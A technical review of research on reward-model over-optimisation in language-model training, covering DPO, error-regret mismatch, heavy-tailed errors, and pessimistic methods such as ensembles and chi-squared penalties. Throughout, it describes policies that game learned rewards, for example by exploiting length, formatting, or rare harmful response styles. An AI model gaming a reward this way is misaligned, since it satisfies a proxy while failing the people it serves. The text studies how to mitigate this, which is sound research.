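Policies trained with DPO can deteriorate in the same way, even though DPO has no separate reward model for them to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC (a similar method whose loss is zero once the implicit reward gap reaches 1), trying seven values of β for each. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

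As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell for all three methods. When β allowed the policy to move far from the reference model, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually did best after a quarter of an epoch, so stopping after one epoch, the usual precaution for explicit reward models, would have been too late. The 1-billion-parameter model started to deteriorate almost at once. IPO was affected least, with little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters, which fits the stability that Agarwal and colleagues found for a similar squared loss.

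Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Their best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning one, so the data do not favour either of their formulas over the other.

The policies exploited length, among other features. Length explained more of the variation in implicit rewards for the smallest model than for the larger ones, and more when β kept the policy close to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a policy with limited capacity relies more on simple features. Adding a length penalty changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence but did not prevent over-optimisation.

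One cause is the weakness Fisch and colleagues identified in DPO, which is that the loss does not determine how much probability goes to responses outside the dataset. For example, if one label prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy changes the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. If A and B started out equally likely, giving each a probability of 50% is optimal, but so is giving each 0.01% and some unseen response C the remaining 99.98%. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences, and with all three losses it moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair.

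### Low error, high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri and colleagues, 2025) proves when a sufficiently low error on its dataset makes a reward model safe to optimise. The paper measures the outcome by regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one. It calls a data distribution safe if every reward model whose average error on it is below ε leads to an optimised policy with regret below some limit L. If low error and high regret can occur together, the paper calls this an error-regret mismatch.

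Their first result is that a data distribution is safe for a small enough ε if it gives every possible response some probability. How small ε must be depends on the probability of the rarest response. A language model can produce so many responses that some are bound to be extremely rare, and no realistic amount of training would make the error small enough.

For any fixed ε, a distribution is unsafe if some bad policy produces only responses that are rare in the data. For example, a reward model might be exactly right except on a set of harmful responses that make up one in a million of the data. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model gives these responses a 1 instead of a 0, its average error is only 0.000001, but a policy that maximises this reward can still produce harmful responses every time. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that refuses to explain how to build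 a bomb but has rarely been scored on harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. If the reward model overrates answers in that style, the policy may learn to give them.

Adding the missing style to the dataset does not always solve the problem. Suppose there are 10,000 such styles with no responses in common. Their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at least one style makes up no more than 0.01% of any dataset. If ε is 0.001, every possible data distribution is unsafe.

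Similar results hold when training includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy. With a KL penalty, a modest reward is often enough to make a rare response common. Suppose a harmful response has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, and all other responses have a reward of 0. With a penalty weight of β = 0.05, the optimal policy gives the harmful response half the time if its reward is 0.05 · ln(1,000,000), or about 0.69.

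These worst-case results show that some reward model with low error would lead to a bad policy, but they don't show that ordinary training would find that reward model. Neural networks generalise, so a model that has learned to penalise harmful answers in English may also penalise them when they contain emojis. Fluri and colleagues leave open how far the worst cases account for failures such as jailbreaks.

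### When errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that the penalty cannot guarantee this if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

Their proof uses a policy that nearly always behaves like the reference policy but occasionally gives a response with a very high reward. For example, the policy could give responses with rewards above t with probability 1/t, while keeping the relative probabilities the same among responses above t and among the rest. This raises the average reward by about 1 or more, however large t is. The KL divergence from the reference policy depends on how likely that policy was to give responses with rewards above t.

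| Threshold t | KL if the chance of exceeding t was 1/t³ | If it was e^(−t) | If rewards are standard normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 500 |

Only the first column is heavy-tailed, and there the KL divergence required shrinks towards zero. The policy can reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence by making rewards above t slightly more common still. If the extreme rewards are errors, its responses are on average no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Reinforcement learning won't necessarily find such a policy, since other policies can also score very highly.

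The result is different when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. If quality is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average quality grows without limit as β approaches zero.

#### Tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined the distribution of rewards from two open reward models. They used Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B Chat and found that the rewards were approximately normally distributed. Rewards from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model for 30,000 sequences of random tokens also looked approximately normal. Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous.

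Random sampling rarely reaches the tail of a distribution, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring sequence got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's responses, and Llama's probability of producing it was about e^(−1340). A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The researchers found no sign of heavy tails, though they searched only a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

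If reward models have light tails, heavy-tailed errors do not explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the declines probably happened because errors depend on quality, as in the example with the rambles. In one of their own examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model makes errors only on responses with quality between −1 and 1, and these errors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A reward of 10 is then far more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large error than from a response whose quality is 10, so strict selection picks mediocre responses.

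#### Replacing the KL divergence

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting the Rényi divergence instead of the KL divergence. The Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio π/π_ref over the policy's responses before taking the logarithm, so a response that becomes a million times more likely counts for much more than it does in the KL divergence, which averages the logarithms. In the first column of the table, the Rényi divergence rises from 2.4 at t = 10 to 6.9 at t = 1,000, while the KL divergence falls towards zero.

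Zhang and colleagues proved that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions. The limit also kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than a KL penalty did in experiments with artificially heavy tails and with token sequences chosen to attack the reward model. But limiting reward inflation does not correct a reward model that moderately overrates a common kind of bad response.

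### Does accuracy predict usefulness?

Held-out accuracy gives little weight to rare responses that optimisation could make common. It also does not measure the size of the reward gaps, which affects how fast a policy learns.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* analyses this effect through the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses. This variance equals half the average squared reward gap between two random responses to the same prompt. If a policy has a separate adjustable score for each response, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores, training without a KL penalty changes the score of response y at a rate of

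π(y|x) · (r(x,y) − average reward)

When all the likely responses have nearly the same reward, this is close to zero for each of them. It is also close to zero for responses that the policy almost never gives, whatever their reward.

For example, suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. The policy gives A and B about half the time each, and C once in a million attempts. One reward model scores A, B and C at 0.01, 0 and −1, which is the correct order. Another scores them at 0.5, −0.5 and 1, which ranks only one of the three pairs correctly. At the start of training, the second model raises the probability of A 100 times as fast as the first, because the policy almost always gives A or B and the second model's scores for those two are 100 times as far apart. But if training with the second model continues long enough and β is small enough, the policy will switch to C, the worst response.

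The paper proves that the minimum time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. The result applies to true quality as well as to the learned reward. For policies whose responses can be adjusted separately, the paper also proves that training on a perfectly accurate reward model can improve true quality arbitrarily more slowly than training on one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy sometimes gave better results than training on the true reward, because the proxy had a higher variance.

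These results concern how fast the policy trains, not how good it eventually becomes. They also require rewards on a common scale, since doubling every reward quadruples the variance. Best-of-n sampling is unaffected because it uses only the order of the rewards. This may be one reason Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores predicted best-of-n results much better than they predicted PPO results.

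The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may give clearly different rewards to one policy's typical responses and nearly equal rewards to another's, so no ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. This could partly explain the poor results Malik and colleagues saw when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, although the responses being unfamiliar to the reward model could also explain them.

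For implicit rewards, accuracy is an even weaker guide. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between a DPO or SLiC policy's accuracy as a reward model and its win rate. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Test loss may be more informative for explicit reward models. Gao and colleagues found some evidence that proxies with equal loss on held-out pairs reached similar gold rewards at n = 1,000, whether they achieved that loss with a larger model or more data. However, their held-out pairs came from the same policy they then optimised.

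Developers can measure reward variance without new labels by scoring a sample of the policy's responses before training. Low variance suggests that progress will be slow. However, errors in the reward model also add to the variance, so high variance is not evidence that the reward model is good.

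## Pessimism: lowering the reward where the data are thin

A reward estimated from very few comparisons can be much too high or much too low, and optimisation favours responses whose reward is overestimated. Pessimism replaces each estimate with a lower bound, a value that the true reward probably exceeds. The bound is close to the estimate where there are many comparisons and far below it where there are few.

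In the earlier three-armed bandit, response C won its only comparison with A, so its best-fitting reward was infinitely far above A's. With a uniform prior, there is still a 5% chance after one win that fewer than 22% of people prefer C to A. The 95% lower bound on C's reward is therefore 1.24 below A's, and a policy that maximises the lower bound chooses A.

### Why a lower bound helps

Suppose L(y) is a lower bound that holds for every response. Let ŷ be the response with the highest bound and y* any other response, such as the best one. Then

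r(ŷ) ≥ L(ŷ) ≥ L(y*)

so choosing ŷ instead of y* costs at most r(y*) − L(y*). If the bound for one good response is within 0.2 of its true reward, the policy does at most 0.2 worse than that response, however little data there is on the others. Maximising the ordinary estimate offers no such protection. The loss then also includes the amount by which the model overrates the chosen response.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a version of this for rewards fitted to n comparisons. They assume the reward is θᵀz, where z is a fixed vector of m features, and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. As before, dᵢ is the difference between the two feature vectors in pair i. The matrix Σ is the average of dᵢdᵢᵀ over the dataset, so it describes the directions in which compared responses differ.

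They first fit the weights θ̂ by maximum likelihood, then consider every θ for which

√((θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ − θ̂)) ≤ f, where f = C · √((m + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²)

This set contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ. C is an unspecified constant, B limits the length of θ, and λ is a small number that keeps the matrix invertible. γ is the smallest value of σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) over all reward gaps Δ the model allows, so γ is 0.045 if gaps cannot exceed 3.

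The pessimistic value of a policy is its lowest average reward under any θ in the set:

θ̂ᵀu − f · √(uᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹u)

Here u is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, minus a fixed reference vector. The square root has the same form as the standard deviation in the Laplace approximation. Because the penalty uses the policy's average vector, unusual features on different prompts can partly cancel, which makes it gentler than a penalty applied to each response separately.

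The reference vector is subtracted because comparisons do not determine the offset of the reward. If a feature equals 1 for every response, comparisons provide no information about its weight, so without the subtraction every response would look poorly covered. Zhu and colleagues suggest subtracting the most common feature vector in the data.

#### The coverage condition

The policy with the highest pessimistic value falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times

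f · √(u*ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹u*)

where u* is the best policy's value of u. The coverage condition is that the square root must not be too large. It concerns only the best policy, or whichever other policy we want to compete with, so the dataset does not have to cover bad responses.

For example, suppose that the responses differ by one unit in the first feature in 99 of every 100 comparisons, and by one unit in the second feature in the remaining one. If λ is negligible, the square root is about 1 when u* is one unit along the first feature and 10 when u* is one unit along the second. The second case therefore requires about 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

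Zhu and colleagues also construct a case with four responses in which the policy that maximises the maximum-likelihood reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every n above 1, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The first policy's loss persists only if the data on some response stay thin as the rest of the dataset grows, as with C in the bandit. They also prove that no method can improve on the pessimistic policy's worst-case loss by more than a constant factor when coverage is equally good.

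The theorem is harder to apply to a language model whose features change during training. For nonlinear rewards, the error bound includes a term that does not shrink to zero as n grows. Like the Laplace approximation, the theorem also assumes that the model can represent the true reward. Developers therefore use rougher measures of uncertainty, most often disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble.

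### Three ways to combine an ensemble

Suppose five reward models score two responses to the same prompt, after centring so that their offsets match:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance, s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.005 |
| B | 3.5, 3.4, 3.6, 3.5, −1.0 | 2.6 | −1.0 | 4.055 |

B has the higher mean, so the mean rule selects it, while the minimum rule selects A. Under a third rule, the variance penalty described earlier (mean − k·s²), the choice depends on k. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive all three rules from one formula in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*.

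They imagine an adversary who reweights the ensemble members to make a response look as bad as possible. If p gives every member equal weight and Q is the adversary's weighting, the adversary minimises

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

The KL term is the price of ignoring some of the members. This is the usual KL-regularised problem with the sign of the reward reversed, so the solution gives each member a weight proportional to exp(−r/β), where r is that member's score. Substituting these weights back in gives the pessimistic reward:

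r̃ = −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

When β is very large, the adversary cannot afford to move away from equal weights, and r̃ is the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score, and r̃ is the minimum. In between, expanding the logarithm gives

r̃ = mean − s²/(2β) + terms that depend on the shape of the distribution

For a Gaussian distribution, the extra terms are zero, which leaves the variance rule with k = 1/(2β). In the example, B's reward under this rule is 0.6 at β = 1 and 2.4 at β = 10, while A's stays at about 2.0. The two rewards are equal when β is about 3.4.

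The variance here uses a divisor of four, one less than the number of members. Dividing by five instead, as some papers do, raises B's reward at β = 1 from 0.6 to 1.0. Either way, a variance estimated from five members is unreliable, and Hahami and colleagues put its typical relative error at 71%.

#### What the formula does to the policy

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(r̃/β), which is the harmonic mean of the members' factors, exp(r/β). At β = 1, four members would multiply B's probability by 30 to 37, and the fifth would multiply it by 0.37. The harmonic mean of these five factors is only 1.8, compared with 7.4 for A. Using the mean reward instead gives the geometric mean of the factors, which is 13.5 for B. One member's low reward is therefore enough to keep B's factor small under the pessimistic formula, but not under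 the mean.

The variance rule fails when β is small. At β = 0.05, a common setting, it gives B a reward of about −38, although no member scored B below −1.0. The exact formula gives −0.92. Hahami and colleagues note this problem but still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to single low scores.

They also use the same β for the adversary and for the policy's KL penalty, which they acknowledge is a simplification. The adversary's β sets how much to distrust the ensemble, while the KL penalty's β sets how far the policy may move. With a shared β, a developer who lowers it to let the policy learn more would also make the reward more pessimistic.

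Uncertainty does not by itself require pessimism. Hahami and colleagues derive a second formula, β · log E_p[exp(r/β)], by treating the reward as unknown in a Bayesian calculation. This formula raises the reward of uncertain responses, giving B 3.3 at β = 1. If each of the five models were equally likely to be right, B's expected quality would be 2.6, and B would be the better choice on average. A is the better choice only if high scores on unfamiliar responses are wrong more often than the ensemble's scores imply, or if the harm from a bad response outweighs the benefit of a good one.

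### What ensembles achieved in experiments

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024), Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared the three rules using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 1.4 billion, and proxies, most of which had 44 million. The five proxies in each ensemble were trained on the same responses to 46,000 prompts but differed in the initial weights of the scalar head and the order of the examples. In half the experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

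For best-of-n sampling, they drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With 12,500 responses, ensembles gave a gold reward about 30% higher than single proxies when labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. The minimum and variance rules showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when labels were noisy, because a member that greatly overrates a response can still pull the average up.

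Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of β = 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single proxy needed a penalty of β = 0.2, which significantly reduced the final gold reward. The ensemble therefore let the policy move further from its starting point before quality fell.

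The advantage persisted with larger training sets and with proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as large as the policy. Ensembles therefore help in a way that a bigger reward model or more data does not, at least at these small scales.

The best variance coefficient for best-of-n sampling was k = 0.5, which matches Hahami and colleagues' formula at β = 1. For the PPO runs with β = 0.01, the formula gives k = 50. Coste and colleagues found that many reasonable values of k worked well, but they judged those values by the gold reward, as Yang and colleagues did.

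#### Errors that every member shares

These experiments may overstate the benefit of ensembles, because the wrong labels were random. Human judgements, unlike random errors, can consistently favour long or flattering responses, and ensemble members tend to learn the same shortcuts.

Suppose a response has a true quality of 0, but all five members overrate its formatting and score it between 2.9 and 3.1. The mean is 3.0, the minimum is 2.9 and the variance is almost zero, so all three rules prefer it to response A, which scored about 2.0. Adding members would not fix this, because averaging does not remove error that the members share. If half of the variance in each member's error is shared, averaging five members leaves 60% of the error variance, and averaging infinitely many still leaves 50%.

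In *Helping or Herding?*, Google researchers found that a policy optimised against one reward model often did not improve when scored by another trained on the same data. The models therefore had some errors that they didn't share, which an ensemble could reduce. Ensembles beat single models both in reinforcement learning and in selecting among samples, but several kinds of reward hacking remained because all the members made similar mistakes.

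Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately, from different random seeds, generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Separate pretraining makes the members' errors less alike, but few developers can afford to pretrain a language model several times. Even these ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking.

*UMM-RM* (2025) describes an alternative that averages the weights of several reward models to produce a single one. That model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model, but it outputs only one score, so there is no longer any disagreement between models to penalise.

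### Penalising unfamiliar features

A reward model can also give warning of unfamiliar responses through its internal vectors, without an ensemble. *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a second, smaller network to predict the vectors in one of the reward model's layers. The second network sees only ordinary responses from the policy, so its predictions should be good for those and poor for unusual ones. With h for the reward model's vectors and g for the predictions, the pessimistic reward is

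r(x,y) − k · ‖g(x,y) − h(x,y)‖²

Training the predictor requires prompts and samples but no judgements, so the method stays offline. The method reverses a reinforcement learning technique that rewards prediction error to encourage exploration.

The researchers sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama 3.2 3B. They trained the predictor on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of selected answers that were correct, first at the best number of samples and then at 512.

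| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combination did best and nearly eliminated the decline. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty. Lowering the reward where it is uncertain does not fix a bad reward model, and on BigBench-Hard the reward model was actively misleading.

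The penalty, which succeeds even on its own, favours answers that look typical of the policy, and in this case typical answers follow the format. One wrong GSM8K answer, long and detailed but without the required final line, ranked first of 1,000 by reward and 996th after the penalty. A short correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. This preference is useful for mathematics questions with a fixed format, but in open-ended writing it could penalise an unusually good response as heavily as an unusual bad one.

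The choice of features also affects accuracy. On GSM8K with 512 samples, accuracy was 81.0% when the predictor was trained to match the reward model's vectors, and at most 74.9% when it was trained to match the outputs of a random network. Developers also cannot choose the predictor by its prediction error alone. The most accurate predictors selected correct answers 78 to 80% of the time, while simpler ones with about twice the error reached 81 to 82%. A predictor that is too capable also predicts the features of unusual responses well, so the penalty no longer distinguishes them from ordinary ones.

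### The chi-squared penalty

A penalty on the policy can also provide pessimism, without estimating uncertainty for each response. Zhu and colleagues saw the usual KL penalty as one such source of pessimism. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak and propose adding a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence.

Let w = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) be the factor by which the policy has changed a response's probability. The policy's coverage coefficient, C, is the average of w over the policy's own responses. The logarithm of C is the Rényi divergence of order 2, and C equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence.

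C shows how far a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. If the root mean squared error on the reference policy's responses is ε, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

average error on the policy's responses ≤ ε · √C

For example, suppose the reference policy produces a response once in a million attempts and the trained policy produces it 1% of the time. All other responses keep their relative probabilities. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but C is about 101, so the average error could be ten times as large as it is on the reference policy's responses.

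#### How it changes the optimal policy

With the KL penalty alone, the optimal policy satisfies β · log w = r(x,y) minus a term that depends only on the prompt. Huang and colleagues use both penalties, which changes the left-hand side to

β · (w + log w)

For large w, the first term dominates, so w grows roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. The KL penalty is still needed because the chi-squared penalty alone can set some probabilities to exactly zero, which makes it impossible to compute the reward from the policy.

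The difference is large when β is small. Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a million and the reward model gives it a 1, with every other response at 0. At β = 0.05, with the KL penalty alone, the optimal policy gives this response 99.8% of the time. With both penalties, its probability rises only 18-fold, to 18 in a million. If the reward is wrong, the added penalty keeps the policy from giving a bad response almost every time, but it would hold back a rare, excellent response just as strongly.

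Huang and colleagues train the policy directly on comparisons with a method called χPO, which replaces log w with w + log w in the DPO loss and limits the size of the implicit reward gap. In the earlier example, a DPO policy reached a reward gap of 0.8 at β = 0.1 by making the preferred response 148 times as likely and the rejected one a twentieth as likely. A χPO policy reaches the same gap by making the preferred response only five times as likely and the rejected one a fifth as likely.

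#### An example in which the data cannot decide

Huang and colleagues illustrate the advantage with four responses and a dataset of n comparisons. Response A has a true reward of 0.5 and makes up half of the reference policy's output. B and C each have a probability of 1/(2n) under that policy. One of them has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but there is a fair chance that neither appears in the dataset, in which case the data don't show which is better. D has a reward of 0 and makes up the rest of the output.

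Suppose n = 1,000 and the fitted reward happens to favour C when B is the good one. At β = 0.05, the DPO policy gives C 96% of the time. The χPO policy gives C 0.5% of the time and A more than 99% of the time. No method could reliably identify B from these data, but the χPO policy's average reward is only 0.003 below A's.

Developers could make DPO safer by raising β. With β at about 0.15, DPO's average reward is within 0.03 of A's, which is close to the best DPO can do here. That gap is still ten times as large as χPO's, partly because a β large enough to keep C rare also leaves too much probability on D.

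The general theorem resembles the one for pessimistic linear rewards. With a suitable β, χPO's loss relative to any chosen policy shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where C is that policy's coverage coefficient. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the worst-covered policy that training could produce. Huang and colleagues also prove that adding an SFT term to DPO, another proposed form of pessimism, does not solve the problem in general.

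The best β depends on a coverage coefficient that developers usually do not know, and choosing a safe β without it weakens the guarantee to C/√n. The constants also grow exponentially with the range of the true reward. More importantly, the theorem assumes that the responses in the dataset came from the reference policy. If another model wrote them, w no longer measures how well the data cover a response.

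### When another model wrote the responses

Many datasets break that assumption. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from several models, including GPT-4, and developers of smaller models cannot compute the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its responses. For this case, Barla and colleagues propose PEPO, which combines pessimism with an ensemble of DPO policies.

PEPO splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one set of LoRA adapters on each, using a DPO loss that requires slightly smaller reward gaps. It then applies the minimum rule to implicit rewards by giving each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of the resulting models assigns to it.

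Suppose two members give three responses these probabilities, and no correction for offsets is needed:

| Response | First member | Second member | Lower of the two | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 40% | 73% |
| B | 40% | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| C | 10% | 55% | 10% | 18% |

The last column rescales the lower probabilities so that they add up to 100%. A ranks first because both members assign it a high probability, although the second member assigns a higher one to C.

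This rescaling is infeasible over every possible text, but the method can sample without it. It draws a response from the first member and accepts it with probability equal to the lower probability divided by the first member's. A is accepted 80% of the time, B 12.5% and C always. Overall, 55% of draws are accepted, and sampling takes longer the more the members disagree. For most experiments, the researchers used a faster approximation that combines the members' probabilities one token at a time.

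They compared the methods after training on UltraFeedback, measuring how often each policy's responses beat the initial model's on AlpacaEval 2:

| Base model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is probably not due to chance. Each figure comes from the method's best epoch. Ordinary DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. Stopping DPO at its lowest validation loss did not produce its best policy.

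Two or three ensemble members were enough. With more, performance fell on two of the models because each member had fewer comparisons to learn from. Coste and colleagues avoided this by training every member on the full dataset, but members trained on the same labels are more likely to share errors. Training on separate subsets only partly solves that problem, because the same shortcut can appear in every subset.

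PEPO's theoretical guarantee also applies to a setting far from these experiments. It covers only a finite list of prompts and responses with no generalisation between them, and the number of comparisons it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text. Barla and colleagues leave open whether any DPO-like method can have a comparable guarantee for general policies when the source of the data is unknown.

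### Can conservative training backfire?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that more conservative initial training made later reward hacking worse. They trained Qwen3 14B with DPO at β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, then continued each policy with reinforcement learning on GSM8K. They call this second stage online because the policy generates new responses, but the reward came from a fixed ensemble of three 1.7-billion-parameter models.

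They measured the gap between the proxy reward and accuracy, each divided by its starting value, and added up the gap over the steps where it was positive. The total rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. They conclude that developers should calibrate β instead of making it as large as possible.

The experiment has only three settings in one model family, with no error bars. Three unrelated totals would be in increasing order by chance one time in six, so the perfect rank correlation that the researchers emphasise is weak evidence. They also fitted a curve with three parameters to the three totals and used it to recommend a β of at most 1.08. They acknowledge that such a curve can pass through the three points whether or not the relationship is real.

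The three runs started from different policies and also used different penalties for moving away from those policies during reinforcement learning, because the penalty's strength was proportional to the β used for DPO. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of conservative offline training from the effect of the later penalty.

The measure of hacking is also fragile. For the lowest β, the gap fell to about −3 million at one point. That could happen if the first batch contained no correct answers, because the formula would then divide later accuracy by about 0.0000001. The total excludes negative values, so it leaves out most of that run.

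The measurements also don't support the proposed explanation that a high β makes the policy's responses less varied and so pushes them into areas where the reward models are unreliable. The three policies' outputs were almost equally varied, with entropies of 0.81 to 0.82. The paper states that entropy falls as β rises, but the proof in its appendix concludes the opposite. The most conservative policy's responses were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data, although the ensemble disagreed more about them.

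None of this rules out the effect. A policy that stays close to its reference model during DPO can still exploit a reward model later. But the experiment does not test pessimism about rewards, because the second stage maximised the ensemble's mean score without deducting anything for disagreement. Coste and colleagues tested that deduction and found that it reduced over-optimisation.
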